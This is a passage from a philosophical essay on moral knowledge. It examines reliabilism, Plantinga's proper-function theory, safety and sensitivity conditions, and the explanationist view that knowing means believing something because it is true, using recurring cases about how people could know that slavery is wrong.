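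3. Adjust one's confidence in a moral claim to fit. If only one process supports the claim, and there is no other evidence, one's confidence should move towards the truth ratio of that process.

The third stage is more complicated if there is other evidence. Sinhababu imagines drawing a marble from an urn with 99 red marbles and one green one, in a room so dim that his colour vision is only 90 per cent reliable. If the marble looks red, he should be more than 99 per cent confident that it is red. If it looks green, he should be less than 90 per cent confident that it is green. If he misreads both colours equally often, the probability that a green-looking marble is green is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8 per cent. Likewise, even a fairly reliable moral intuition might deserve little trust if there were strong evidence against it.

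Sinhababu proposes two ways of carrying out the second stage. One is to check how often the same process produces true non-moral beliefs. He gives the example of Ed, who admits that wishful thinking has misled him about sports, investments and love but says that it has never been wrong about whether freezing his head will let him live again. Ed should distrust it about that too. Conversely, Galileo's critics would have been wrong to say that a telescope that works for ships might not work for the moons of Jupiter.

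The other way is to look for contradictions. If a process leads some people to believe that genocide is permissible and others to believe that it is not, it has produced false beliefs, whoever is right. Suppose it leads 60 people out of 100 to one answer and 40 to the opposite one. Its truth ratio on that question is then either 0.6 or 0.4, and both are poor. This calculation requires only psychological facts about how people form their beliefs and the assumption that the two answers cannot both be true.

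But the calculation can show only that a process is unreliable, not that it is reliable. If 95 people agree and five do not, the truth ratio could be either 0.95 or 0.05, because the level of agreement is the same in both cases. In a town where nearly everyone accepts slavery, for example, people would rarely contradict each other about it, even though the view most of them share is false.

The result also depends on how we divide up the processes. Sinhababu asks whether disagreement about sexual morality counts against disgust about sex, disgust in general, or emotion as a whole. He lists slavery among the questions on which people have disagreed greatly for centuries. If Rosa and the planter both relied on emotion, and emotion is a single process, then the planter's mistakes count against Rosa's belief. If she responded to what enslaved people said, while he believed what it suited him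 to believe, they used different processes, and his mistakes don't count against her belief. Psychologists might be able to find out which of these is correct without deciding whether slavery is wrong. If they found that the planter's belief came from wishful thinking, the poor record of wishful thinking elsewhere would discredit his belief as much as it discredits Ed's.

To show that any moral belief is likely to be true, Sinhababu has to rely on a process's success with non-moral beliefs. His main example is introspection. People are good at telling how bright a colour looks to them or how loud a sound seems. Some philosophers hold that people also learn by introspection that pleasure is good. If so, Sinhababu argues, that belief is probably true too. He also hypothesizes, partly as an illustration, that all other basic moral beliefs come from emotional responses, which are unreliable because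 they produce so many contradictions. Ethical hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only displeasure bad, would then follow.

Introspection may not produce the belief that pleasure is good. It can tell someone that she is enjoying her music and wants it to continue. But she may be making a further judgement about the experience when she believes that her enjoyment is good, in the sense that gives other people a reason to promote it. An error theorist, who thinks that nothing is good in this sense, could accept every result about colours and sounds and still deny that introspection reveals goodness. To answer the error theorist, Sinhababu would have to show that goodness is a feature of the experience in the way that loudness is. The first stage, deciding which process produced the belief, therefore depends on a contested claim about value.

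His example of large numbers has a similar weakness. People tend to treat millions and billions as more alike than they are. When researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 seabirds from an oil spill, the median answers were $80, $78 and $88. Sinhababu suggests that a single unreliable process explains both errors. It may, but the similar pattern is not enough to show this, because people might instead have decided roughly how much they could spare for seabirds, whatever the number.

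A process that is reliable about one subject may not be reliable about another. Sinhababu discusses the suggestion that people's ability to detect other people also leads them to believe in gods. This ability is very reliable about people, so his method would count that success as evidence for gods, although he presumes that beliefs in gods are false. He accepts that his method goes wrong here, but replies that people cannot do without induction even though it sometimes fails. This is a reasonable defence of induction, but a moral sceptic can say that moral beliefs are more like beliefs in gods than like Galileo's beliefs about moons. The success of a process with non-moral beliefs does not show that she is mistaken.

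If Sinhababu's argument did establish hedonism, it would give Rosa a strong reason to condemn slavery as it actually was, because of the misery slavery caused. But she also thinks it wrong to own even someone who has a kind master and has grown content with his life, and a hedonist could object to that only if it reduced the total balance of pleasure over displeasure.

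## Proper function: moral faculties working as they were meant to

If a blow to the head gave Silas moral hunches that were always right, simple reliabilism would count them as knowledge. Plantinga thinks knowledge requires more than a reliable process. In *Proper Functionalism*, Boyce and Plantinga describe Sam, whose brain lesion makes him believe all sorts of things, most of them wildly false. One of the true ones is that he has a brain lesion. He has no evidence for this and puts his odd opinions down to an original turn of mind. The process that produces his belief about the lesion never goes wrong, because only people with this kind of lesion undergo it, but Sam still does not know that he has one.

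A moral case is even easier to construct. Suppose a tumour makes a man believe that whistling is wicked, that he may hit anyone in a green coat, and that slavery is wrong. If the process behind the last belief never produces any other, it cannot produce a false belief, since slavery is wrong. But his belief, like Colin's, is not knowledge.

A reliabilist can answer that the tumour as a whole mostly produces false beliefs, but this brings back the problem of how broadly to describe a process. Goldman suggests that Plantinga, who needs to say which faculties people have, has the same problem. In *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), Plantinga replies that his theory is merely incomplete without a list of faculties, whereas Goldman's gives wrong results however one describes the process. This reply is probably too quick, because Plantinga also requires that beliefs of the relevant sort be likely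 to be true, so he needs some way to decide what sort that is. But he can at least say that a tumour is not a faculty, because it has no function.

### Plantinga's four conditions

According to Plantinga, a belief has warrant, roughly, if and only if it meets four conditions:

1. The faculties that produce it are working properly.
2. The believer is in an environment sufficiently like the one that suits those faculties.
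3. The part of the design plan that governs the belief aims at truth.
4. That part of the plan is a good one, so a belief that results from following it in such an environment is very likely to be true.

A design plan specifies how something is supposed to work. Plantinga treats it as a set of triples, each consisting of a circumstance, a response and a purpose. When someone is resting, for instance, her heart should beat about 55 to 80 times a minute to circulate her blood. Similarly, when she sees someone torment an animal, the plan might call for her to believe that this is wrong, in order to give her a true belief.

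The plan also covers growth, so a small child can have bizarre beliefs without anything being wrong with her. A toddler who thinks that breaking five cups by accident is naughtier than breaking one on purpose may be developing as she should. But the plan does not cover every situation. A radio's design may include a circuit breaker for power surges but not specify how the radio should work at the bottom of the Mindanao Trench. Human moral faculties may likewise have no proper response to some questions, such as how many people there should be in a million years.

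Plantinga adds that when a belief meets the conditions, it has more warrant the more firmly the person holds it. This seems to favour Una, who has never questioned her belief, over someone who took the slaveholders' arguments seriously and is slightly less sure as a result. But on his view, proper function also governs how firmly people hold their beliefs. If Una is certain only because she has never heard an objection, she may be more certain than she would be if her mind were working properly.

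### A faulty conscience

Plantinga lists right and wrong among the subjects on which human faculties produce beliefs. If he is right, those faculties can presumably break down, as eyesight and memory can. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism* retells a case that Roderick Chisholm credits to Alexius Meinong. An old forest ranger has grown too deaf to hear his wind chimes, though he doesn't realise it. He sometimes hallucinates their sound, and once this happens while the wind really is blowing. He believes the wind is blowing and has every reason to, but he does not know that it is.

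A conscience could fail in the same way. Imagine a woman whose compulsive disorder makes her feel intense guilt about buttons, odd numbers and sugar. Suppose also that slaves produced the sugar in her local shop, and that buying it is wrong. Her belief that she ought not to buy it is true, but it comes from her illness, and she would have held it even if free workers had produced the sugar.

A planter who is wrong about slavery does not necessarily have a faulty conscience, since people with healthy faculties make mistakes. A faulty conscience is also harder to identify than a bad heart. A doctor knows independently what hearts do for the body, but there is no comparable agreement about what a conscience does. The planter feels guilty when he breaks a promise and indignant when a neighbour cheats him. If his conscience responds to his upbringing as most people's would, his mistake probably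 comes from somewhere else.

### A misleading environment

Healthy faculties can also fail in the wrong surroundings. Plantinga describes a child whose seriously confused parents teach him many falsehoods and, by accident, an occasional truth. The child's mind works properly, and his parents mean to teach him only what is true, but he does not know the truths they happen to teach him. Children naturally tend to believe what people tell them, which the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid called the principle of credulity. According to Plantinga, this tendency is designed for situations where other people know the truth and are willing and able to pass it on. He concludes that, in the central cases, a belief based on testimony has warrant only if the speaker holds the belief and has warrant for it.

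Una can therefore know that slavery is wrong if her parents had warrant for believing it. If they picked their moral opinions at random, she can't know it, no matter how well her own mind works. Like virtue reliabilism, the theory also treats Ben and the young man differently, because Ben's adviser had warrant to pass on and the young man's teacher did not.

The planter's daughter may also have healthy faculties, even though her parents and teachers misled her about slavery. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Bergmann bases a theory of justification on Plantinga's conditions, but he drops the one about the environment and requires that the believer not take her belief to be defeated. On his theory, the daughter could be justified in believing that slavery is permissible. The theory also explains why victims of a deceiving demon seem justified, since their minds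 work as they should and would find the truth in the right environment.

A proper-function account has to say which environment is the right one for moral faculties. It cannot just be the usual one, since slavery was usual for so long. A theist can say that God meant children to learn from good and truthful adults. Someone who thinks natural selection shaped human moral faculties has to look at the conditions in which it did so, but adults in early human groups may also have taught their children moral falsehoods, perhaps about outsiders.

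### Local bad luck

Plantinga later accepted that a belief could meet all four conditions and still be true only by luck. In his example, which Boyce and Plantinga repeat, he drives his Chevrolet van to a football match and parks in the coach's space. The coach's staff tow the van away and destroy it. Plantinga, who doesn't know this, tells someone that he owns a Chevrolet van. He does, because he has just won another in a competition, but he hasn't heard about that either. His mind is working properly, and earth is the sort of environment that suits it. He would have known that he owned a Chevrolet van if the staff had left the first one alone.

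He therefore distinguishes the wider environment, with its light, air and other people, from the particular circumstances in which someone forms a belief. The belief amounts to knowledge only if those circumstances are not misleading. But it is difficult to say what makes circumstances misleading:

- Plantinga first suggested that circumstances are misleading if they include some fact that the believer's faculties cannot detect and that would make her belief too improbable if one added it to the facts they can detect.
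- Thad Botham objected with a case in which you see Paul across the street while, thousands of miles away, Paul's uncle falsely tells a friend that Paul has a twin who is visiting him. That fact would make it less probable that you are looking at Paul, but you still know that it is Paul.
- Boyce and Plantinga now suggest that circumstances are misleading if an undetected fact rules out something that the believer's faculties take for granted. Plantinga's took for granted that he still owned the first van.

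Boyce and Plantinga admit they cannot say exactly what it is to take something for granted, and they half expect another counterexample. Still, the revision handles Beth's case well. When she read the message, she took for granted that the rabbi had sent it, but he could not have, because his phone had been stolen.

Fales (2003), in *Alvin Plantinga, Warranted Christian Belief*, criticises the earlier version with a whispering game. Ten people pass on the message "Plato was a philosopher". The third hears "Pluto", but the fourth mishears her and restores the original. The tenth gets the message right and knows that the first player loves Plato, so his belief remains probable even given the two mistakes. Fales says the belief would count as knowledge on Plantinga's test, although the tenth player was lucky. The newer version seems to avoid this result, since the tenth player assumes that the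 others heard correctly. Families hand down moral teaching similarly. If Una's grandfather garbled his mother's reasons for condemning slavery, and Una's father arrived at the right ones by misunderstanding him, Una is in the tenth player's position.

### Truth or cooperation

Some parts of the mind produce beliefs for purposes other than truth. Plantinga imagines a patient with a disease that kills nine people out of ten. He would put anyone else's chances at one in ten, but he is much more hopeful about his own, and his optimism helps him survive. His mind is working properly, but his belief has little warrant. Boyce and Moon, in *An Explanationist Defense of Proper Functionalism*, describe a parent who is convinced that someone fouled her daughter in a basketball game, although nobody could see clearly what happened. Even if she is right, she does not know it, because parental bias produced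 her belief. A planter's belief that the people he owns are contented may have a similar source, since it lets him think well of himself.

Perhaps all moral beliefs are like this. Sterelny and Fraser describe the sceptical idea that an evolutionary explanation of moral thinking makes moral facts redundant. On this view, morality can regulate people's behaviour only if they think of their moral judgements as responses to moral facts. It would then be useful for them to believe in such facts even if there were none. Together with Plantinga's third condition, this suggests an argument against moral knowledge:

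1. People have moral faculties because those faculties helped their ancestors cooperate.
2. The faculties would have helped just as much if the moral beliefs they produced had been false.
3. So their function is to promote cooperation, not to produce true beliefs.
4. A belief has warrant only if the part of the design plan that governs it aims at truth.
5. So moral beliefs have no warrant.

Most of the dispute is about the second premise, because a faculty can both promote cooperation and aim at truth. Plantinga points out that the immediate function of kidneys is to remove waste from the blood, and their further function is to keep the person alive. Eyesight also helps keep people alive, by showing them where things are. If moral faculties helped people cooperate by giving them true beliefs about how to treat one another, they meet the third condition.

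An ethical naturalist can defend this possibility fairly easily. Suppose an act is wrong because it damages people's ability to live together on decent terms. Then someone who notices such damage will cooperate better because she is getting moral matters right. But the naturalist has to be careful about whose cooperation counts, since planters could cooperate very well with one another in catching fugitive slaves. An ethical non-naturalist has a harder task, because she has to explain why it would have helped anyone to have true beliefs about a property that makes no difference to survival.

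Richard Joyce and Sharon Street have developed two of the best-known evolutionary arguments against moral realism. Wisdom (2017), in *Proper‐Function Moral Realism*, argues that a form of realism based on proper function can answer both. One advantage of thinking in terms of function is that an evolutionary origin is not automatically a defect, since eyes also evolved and are for seeing. But a realist who takes this approach still has to show that moral faculties are for finding moral truths, and the fact that they evolved is not enough to show this.

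Rosa's belief may also depend on faculties other than her moral feelings. Boyce and Moon allow a belief to have warrant even if bias helps to sustain it, as long as properly working faculties aimed at truth would have been enough to produce and sustain it. A mother biased in favour of her daughter can still know from the coach that the girl is the best athlete on the team. Likewise, Rosa's sympathies might have evolved only to promote cooperation, while her reasoning about the testimony of enslaved people aimed at truth. But that reasoning needs at least one moral starting point, which would also have to come from a faculty aimed at truth.

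Even a faculty that aims at truth may be badly designed. Boyce and Plantinga imagine an incompetent angel who tries to create people with mostly true beliefs but makes people whose beliefs are mostly absurd. Any true beliefs these people have are true by luck. Human moral faculties have a mixed record, and a sceptic could say that they are badly designed too.

A good design can also include compromises. A straight stick looks bent in water because a visual system that avoided every illusion might need a larger brain or have other drawbacks. Plantinga says a belief based on such an illusion lacks warrant, because that response is in the design plan only as a compromise and does not directly serve the purpose of producing true beliefs. Perhaps people feel little about the suffering of distant strangers because they would otherwise have no energy left for their own children. If so, the impression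 that a distant plantation doesn't much matter is a kind of moral illusion. People can learn to correct for distance in moral matters, just as they learn that the road ahead on a hot day is not really wet.

### Whether a design plan needs a designer

Ordinarily, anything with a design plan has a designer. Plantinga takes radios and refrigerators as his central examples, but he concedes that it is "perhaps possible" for evolution to have given people their design plans without direction from God or anyone else. Later in the book, he argues that naturalism cannot account for proper function after all. Graham, in *Intelligent Design and Selective History*, sets out the argument as follows:

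1. People are right to say that hearts, eyes and other parts of living things have functions, and that they can work properly or badly.
2. No naturalistic theory can adequately explain what this amounts to.
3. A theist can explain it, because she can say that the parts work properly when they work as their designer intended.
4. So anyone who believes in proper function has a powerful reason to believe in God.

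Graham rejects the second premise. He thinks that natural selection can give things functions just as a designer can. In a leafy place where birds hunt beetles, for example, green beetles are harder to see than brown ones and leave more offspring, until nearly all the beetles are green. Camouflage is then the function of their colour. In general, a trait has a certain effect as its function if it meets three conditions:

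1. It is a copy of earlier traits of the same type.
2. Those earlier traits had the effect.
3. Selection favoured that type of trait because they had the effect.

The heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping it. They also made a thumping noise, but selection did not favour them for that, so the noise is only a side effect.

Plantinga rejects such theories because of a case in which a Hitler-like madman has his scientists damage some victims' eyesight in a way that their children inherit. His henchmen then kill those whose sight is still good. The damaged eyes spread through selection, but they do not seem to be working properly. Graham denies that the case refutes his view. He notes that on Plantinga's own account someone could redesign human faculties, even for a malicious purpose, and they would then work properly according to the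 new plan and badly according to the old one. One could say the same about the victims' eyes, which suit the madman's purposes but not the purposes for which eyes evolved.

On Graham's theory, whether moral faculties aim at truth depends on their history. This includes cultural as well as genetic history, because he says that customs can also have functions if people copy them for their effects. Suppose people passed on the practice of hearing both sides of a quarrel because those who did so made fewer unjust decisions. The practice could then have the function of leading people to moral truths, even if no inherited instinct did. But people also copy customs for worse reasons. For example, a sermon in favour of slavery might survive because it reassures the people who pay the preacher.

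A philosopher can accept Plantinga's four conditions without settling whether God exists. Boyce and Moon quote his remark that his rejection of naturalistic accounts of function "is not really part of the epistemology". He compares it to his belief that there could be no matter without God, which he would not call a part of physics. *Reliabilism, proper function, and serendipitous malfunction* (2007) criticizes his treatment of warrant as limited by an assumption of creationism. That criticism may be fair as applied to his explanation of function, but accepting the four conditions does not require that assumption.

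A theist can therefore say that God gave people moral faculties that aim at the truth, and that this is how Rosa knows slavery is wrong. An atheist can say the same of natural selection or culture. Rosa does not need to decide who is right, just as she does not need a theory of eyesight to know what she sees. But the four conditions only describe what would make moral knowledge possible. If neither God nor any natural process gave people faculties that aim at moral truth, nobody meets the third condition, and even Rosa does not know that slavery is wrong.

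### Swampman

Ernest Sosa objects that a creature with no design plan could have knowledge. He adapts a story by Donald Davidson in which lightning strikes near a swamp and happens to arrange some matter into an exact duplicate of Davidson. This "Swampman" walks away and forms beliefs just as Davidson would have. He has no designer and no evolutionary history, but it seems he could soon know that there is a tree in front of him.

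Suppose the lightning produces a duplicate of Rosa instead. The next morning, the duplicate sees an overseer flogging a man and judges it wrong. She notices everything Rosa would have noticed and can give all of Rosa's reasons. If Rosa would have known that the flogging was wrong, it seems odd to deny that her duplicate knows it too.

Boyce and Plantinga make three replies:

- It is not clear that a person could come into existence by accident in this way.
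- If she could, perhaps she could also acquire a design plan by accident, in which case she might meet Plantinga's conditions.
- If she has no design plan, there is no way that she is supposed to form beliefs, so it is an accident that her way of forming them leads to the truth.

The second reply is risky, because if a design plan can appear without any history or designer, having one may amount to little more than being reliable. Boyce and Moon recognise this danger and support the third reply with a story about a clock. A prankster spins the hands of Gloria's clock and runs off without looking at them. By chance, they stop at exactly the right time, and the clock goes on working. Three hours later, Gloria looks at it and correctly believes that it is almost three o'clock. The clock is now reliable, but Boyce and Moon think she does not know the time, because the clock is right only by chance.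 They think Swampman's beliefs fall short of knowledge for the same reason.

The clock is a good answer to the claim that reliability is enough, but Rosa's duplicate, unlike the clock, can listen to objections and change her mind. If she did so for ten years, it would be hard to insist that all her moral judgements were right only by accident. A proper functionalist might agree that she has knowledge by then. Graham suggested to Boyce and Moon that an accidental change to someone's eyesight could acquire a new function if feedback explained why the change persisted. Rosa's duplicate might acquire truth-directed moral faculties in the same way, because she keeps the habits of judgement that survive criticism. But this would not give her moral knowledge on the first morning, before she has had any feedback.

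Plantinga himself is less strict about a similar case. William Hasker imagines Geoffrey, who is blind because of a random mutation that also lets him find his way by sensing magnetic fields. Plantinga says Geoffrey may have acquired a new design plan. If he hasn't, Plantinga says, his beliefs about where he is strictly lack warrant but have it in an extended sense. One could say the same of Rosa's duplicate, but then it is less clear that Silas should lack warrant.

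### Whether proper function is enough

BonJour thinks proper function may be necessary for knowledge but not sufficient. In *Proper Function and the Conditions for Warrant*, Boone reports BonJour's argument that Plantinga's examples of malfunction may just be Gettier cases. If so, they show that knowledge requires something in addition to good reasons, but not that good reasons are unnecessary. BonJour also suggests that proper function might be enough for the kind of knowledge animals have, while distinctively human knowledge also requires some justification.

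Boone concludes that proper function is always necessary for warrant and sometimes sufficient. By his count, Plantinga rejects ten rival theories because a malfunctioning mind could meet their conditions. But Plantinga argues in only four cases that a rival's conditions are unnecessary for warrant, and there he uses examples such as beliefs based on perception and memory. On Boone's definition, a belief has warrant if and only if it meets Plantinga's conditions and either the faculties involved are sufficient to produce it or the person is justified in holding it. Beliefs that someone holds solely on the basis of an argument always require justification.

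This fits the difference between the farmhand and Arthur. The farmhand saw the flogging and can know that it was wrong without an argument. Arthur relies entirely on his argument about the law, so he needs justification for its premises, and he has none for the main one. But Plantinga can deny that Arthur has knowledge without Boone's extra condition, because he already holds that the warrant of an inferred belief depends on the warrant of the beliefs it is inferred from.

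Boyce and Plantinga would add that justification cannot replace proper function. The forest ranger has all the reasons an internalist could require, but he still lacks knowledge because his hearing has failed. They argue that someone could meet any combination of conditions about good reasons, causal links and reliability by accident, and that often only the design plan explains why it was an accident. They also recommend Bergmann's theory, which holds that justification is itself largely a matter of proper function. If Bergmann is right, Boone's second condition is closer to Plantinga's view than it appears.

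BonJour's objection is strongest when a person has no reason for a belief. Suppose God gave Silas his blank hunches so that he would have true moral beliefs. His conviction that the elder sister acted wrongly could then meet all four of Plantinga's conditions, although he barely followed the story of the inheritance. Boyce and Moon mention one way to deny that he knows this. Adults have beliefs about which mental powers people have, so an adult who finds himself with an unfamiliar one should doubt it until he has some evidence that it works. A small child with the same gift would have no such reason for doubt, and it is less strange to say that she knows.

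## Non-accidental truth: safety, sensitivity and explanatory connection

Proper functionalists often say that someone lacks knowledge because her belief is true only by accident. Other philosophers have tried to explain what makes a belief's truth accidental without asking what the believer's faculties are for. Modalists consider what she would have believed if things had been different. Explanationists consider whether the truth of her belief is connected to why she holds it.

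### Sensitivity and safety

Modalists rely mainly on two conditions, which they describe in terms of possible worlds, or complete ways things could have been. A world is nearby if it is very similar to the actual one. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it, by the same method, had it been false. It is safe if her method could not easily have led her to a false belief. Let p be what she believes, and let B(p) mean that she believes p by the method she actually used. A first attempt to put the conditions in symbols is:

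- Sensitivity: ¬p □→ ¬B(p). In the nearest worlds where p is false, she does not believe p by that method.
- Safety: B(p) → p, in every nearby world. Wherever she believes p by that method, p is true.

Here "¬" means "not", and "A □→ C" means that if A were the case, C would be the case.

The man who read 3:43 from a stopped clock fails both tests. If it had been 3:50, he would still have believed it was 3:43, so his belief is not sensitive. He could easily have looked at the clock a few minutes later and been wrong, so his belief is not safe either.

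These versions do not work for basic moral truths. Many moral realists think such truths are necessary, meaning true in every possible world. Slavery could have been less cruel than it was, but a practice exactly like actual slavery in every non-moral respect would be wrong in any world. Suppose Colin came to believe that this practice is wrong by tossing a coin. His belief is still true in every possible world. On a once-standard account, "if A were the case, C would be" is false only if C fails in one of the nearest worlds where A holds, so it is true if A holds in no world. Colin's belief is therefore trivially sensitive. It is also trivially safe, because the practice is wrong in every nearby world, whatever he believes.

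Korman and Locke (2020), in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, reject the account of conditionals that leads to this result. Without that account, we can ask what Rosa would have believed if slavery had, impossibly, been permissible while everything else stayed the same. She would have read the same testimony and condemned slavery just as firmly, so her belief seems insensitive. But it is unclear why what she would believe in an impossible situation should affect whether she knows that slavery is wrong.

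A better repair is to look at what else the method would have led the person to believe. In *The Reliability Challenge in Moral Epistemology*, Lutz defines safety as requiring every belief that the method produces in nearby worlds to be true (B(q) → q, for every proposition q and every nearby world). Colin's belief is now unsafe, because his coin could easily have landed tails, and he would then have believed that slavery is permissible.

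Williamson judges safety by cases in which a similar person comes to believe a similar proposition in a similar way. Such cases matter for the young man whose teacher condemned slavery because of a false principle about working for another person's profit. If the teacher is firmly attached to his principle, he could not easily have said that slavery is permissible, so the young man could not easily have been wrong about slavery. But the young man could easily have asked about the baker's paid assistant instead, and the teacher would have given him a false answer based on the same principle. His belief about slavery is unsafe if the two questions are similar enough. Williamson admits that we may be unable to say how similar cases must be without relying on the notion of knowledge. Safety is therefore more useful for explaining verdicts that people already accept than for settling disputed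 ones.

### Growing up somewhere else

Williamson pointed out that Una knows the earth is round even though she might have been raised to think it flat. Safety explains why. A world in which she belongs to a flat-earth society is too unlike the actual one for her mistake there to count against her knowledge. A moral realist can say the same about a world in which she belongs to a slaveholding society and accepts slavery. Critics who think that only the slaveholding society counts need a reason for treating the two cases differently, and Williamson suspects that they have already assumed that nobody knows slavery is wrong.

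Williamson also argues that anyone who grants that moral beliefs can be true has no special reason to deny that they can be safe. A safe belief must be true throughout a small region of worlds around the believer, while a true belief needs to be true in only one.

An opponent can reply that this depends on where the believer lives. In 1850 a girl in Cincinnati lived just across the Ohio River from Kentucky, where slavery was legal and respectable people defended it. There was no similar community of flat-earthers nearby. If Una had been that girl, and her parents had nearly taken a farm in Kentucky, a world in which she grew up among slaveholders would have been close.

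Even so, her belief might have been safe. If her parents would have gone on condemning slavery in Kentucky and taught her to do the same, trusting them could not easily have given her a false belief. If they would have adopted their new neighbours' opinions, trusting them could easily have done so. This seems right, because it makes Una's knowledge depend on her parents' judgement and not on how close they lived to people who were wrong.

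The opponent can also point to a difference in how people formed the two beliefs. The hull of a departing ship disappears before its mast because the earth is round, and observations like this are part of the reason people believe it is round. It is less obvious that the wrongness of slavery explains why anyone believes slavery is wrong.

### Modal Security

Justin Clarke-Doane and Dan Baras defend a principle, Modal Security, on which this difference matters only if it bears on safety or sensitivity. *Knowledge is Believing Something Because It's True* (Bogardus and Perrin 2020) reports the principle as the claim that evidence undermines a belief, as opposed to rebutting it, only if it gives the believer reason to doubt that her belief is sensitive or safe. The visitor who learns that red lights are shining on the widgets has such a reason, because the widgets would have looked red whatever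 their colour.

The principle would allow a moral realist to admit that moral facts had no influence on her basic moral beliefs and still keep them, provided she could show that they are both safe and sensitive. Clarke-Doane supports the principle by pointing out that a safe and sensitive belief is more or less bound to be true. He finds it hard to see how any information could oblige someone to give up a belief without threatening her judgement that it was bound to be true.

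Bogardus and Perrin reply with an example. The most accurate clock in the world hangs in Smith's office, but someone has left a radioactive isotope beside it. When the isotope decays, which could happen at any moment, the clock will freeze at 8:22. It has not yet decayed when Smith reads the clock at 8:22. The clock is still working, so she seems to know that it is 8:22. But she could easily have looked a little later and read "8:22" from a frozen clock, so her belief is neither safe nor sensitive. If knowledge requires neither condition, it is puzzling that evidence should have to cast doubt on one of them to undermine a belief.

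They also use the example directly against Modal Security. Suppose Smith knew about the isotope all along and now learns that the clock has in fact frozen. This undermines her belief about the time, although she was already sure that the belief was unsafe. A modalist might reply that the belief is now even less safe. To block this reply, Bogardus and Perrin add a second isotope that could restart the clock, and adjust the probabilities so that the belief is exactly as unsafe as before.

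Dario Mortini defends safety by counting only worlds in which the believer's environment is the same. The isotope's decay would change Smith's environment, so worlds where it decays don't count, and her belief is safe after all. Bogardus and Perrin (2023) object in *A Defense of Explanationism against Recent Objections* that this makes safety too easy to achieve. They imagine someone who teleports uncontrollably, too fast to tell where he is. He shouts "Waffle House!" and happens to be right. In every nearby world where he forms that belief in the same environment, a Waffle House, it is true, so Mortini's condition would count his lucky guess as safe. If Una's parents had picked their moral opinions at random, and we held her surroundings fixed, they would teach her that slavery is wrong in every world that counted, so her belief would also count as safe.

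Korman and Locke look for beliefs that are safe from the believer's point of view but that she should still give up. One example comes from their later paper, *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat*. Fred believes Fermat's Last Theorem because he remembers a mathematician telling him that someone had proved it. He then learns that his informant was from a society of Fermat's descendants, who know nothing about any proof but want to profit from the theorem's reputation. The society had singled Fred out, and it always persuades the people it targets. He should now suspend his belief. But as long as he accepts the theorem, he will think it could not have been false, and he knows the society was bound to persuade him. From his point of view, then, he could not easily have been wrong.

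Clarke-Doane and Baras can answer that safety also covers similar propositions. People who spread claims for profit might easily have told Fred something false about another theorem. Whether this answer works depends on whether Fred's method was trusting testimony, trusting this society or trusting people with ulterior motives, so the generality problem arises again.

Their example of Neora is harder to answer. She finds it intuitively clear that there is an all-powerful deity. She then learns that she lives in a computer simulation. Its designers found, after endless trial and error, that they could produce conscious inhabitants only by giving them a strong disposition to believe in such a deity. Neora accepts all this, and accepts that the deity, if it exists, had nothing to do with her belief. But she defends the belief as follows:

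1. There is an all-powerful deity.
2. Nothing could easily have prevented such a being from existing.
3. In every nearby world where Neora exists, she believes in the deity, because the simulation would otherwise have broken down.
4. So she could not easily have been wrong about whether there is a deity.

It would be irrational for her to keep her belief on this basis. Crummett gives a similar example about goblins who believe in a divine Judge. From their own perspective the belief is safe, but it has no connection with any Judge. Widening safety to cover similar propositions does not obviously help, because only this belief would have served the designers' purpose.

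Korman and Locke think that Neora's belief in the deity is undermined simply by her learning that the existence of such a deity does not explain it. They argue that appealing to a rule against using the belief to defend itself assumes what a theory of undermining evidence is supposed to explain. If she may not rely on the belief, something must already have undermined it. Their view also answers Clarke-Doane's argument. The discovery threatens Neora's judgement that her belief was bound to be true, because it takes away her grounds for the first step. It does so without giving her a positive reason to think the belief unsafe, since she is left unable to tell whether it is safe.

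### Believing something because it is true

Bogardus and Perrin conclude that knowledge is believing something because it is true. More precisely, a person knows something if and only if its truth plays a crucial role in explaining why she believes it. To find the crucial facts, we remove unnecessary details from the explanation until removing anything more would make it fail. For example, you believe there is a computer in front of you because it looks that way, and it looks that way because there is one. An explanation that stopped at how things look would be incomplete. Bogardus and Perrin also point out that people often discredit a belief by saying "You just believe that because..." and giving a reason unrelated to its truth.

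The view gives good results for most of the people who are right about slavery by luck. Colin came to believe that slavery is wrong because a coin landed heads. The man with the tumour believes it because of the tumour, which would have had the same effect on him whatever was wrong with slavery. The young man believes it because his teacher objects to anyone working for another's profit, and that is not what makes slavery wrong.

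The results are stranger for Sam, whose brain lesion makes him believe that he has a brain lesion. Bogardus and Perrin would accept that he knows this if the lesion produced only that belief, and produced it because he has a lesion. They compare such a lesion to very unusual but highly reliable testimony. In Plantinga's story the lesion also produces many false beliefs, which they think makes it less clear that Sam knows. Most people will probably still think he doesn't know in either case, since he has no idea why he believes he has a lesion.

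Moral knowledge raises a further difficulty, because it is hard to see how a necessary truth could explain why anyone believes anything. Bogardus and Perrin answer that people can grasp some necessary truths directly. Someone believes that 2 + 2 = 4 because the fact is before her mind, much as she believes in the computer because it is before her eyes. They deny that any appearance comes between the thinker and the fact, and conclude that illusion is impossible in such cases. When people's intuitions seem to conflict, they suggest, somebody may have misdescribed what she finds intuitive.

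If moral knowledge works in this way, Rosa believes that owning people is wrong because she has grasped that it is. But the planter, who finds it intuitive that owning people is permissible, would have to be confused about which proposition he has in mind. Perhaps he really finds it intuitive that people should do the work they are suited to. Such confusion is not very plausible in a man who has bought and sold people for years and knows which practice he is defending.

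### The sunrise and the $2 profit

Nobody believes that the sun will rise tomorrow because it will rise tomorrow, since future events do not cause present beliefs. Yet people know that it will rise. Bogardus and Perrin try to find an explanatory connection in four steps:

1. A person believes that the sun rises every day because she has often seen it rise.
2. She has often seen it rise because it rises every day.
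3. So she believes that it rises every day because it does.
4. She deduces that it will rise tomorrow, which lets her see the truth of that conclusion, and she believes it because it is true.

The last step depends on their account of deduction. They say the conclusion of a sound argument is already there in the premises. Someone who follows the argument can see that the conclusion is true, just as someone who puts a jigsaw together can see the picture.

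*Consequences of Explanationism* (Davies, 2025, *Organon F*) gives a simple counterexample. Jones pays $7 for something and sells it for $8, then pays $9 to get it back and sells it again for $10, and Smith knows about all four transactions. He works out that −7 + 8 − 9 + 10 = 2 and concludes that Jones made $2. Smith now knows this, but he believes it because he did the sum, not because Jones made $2.

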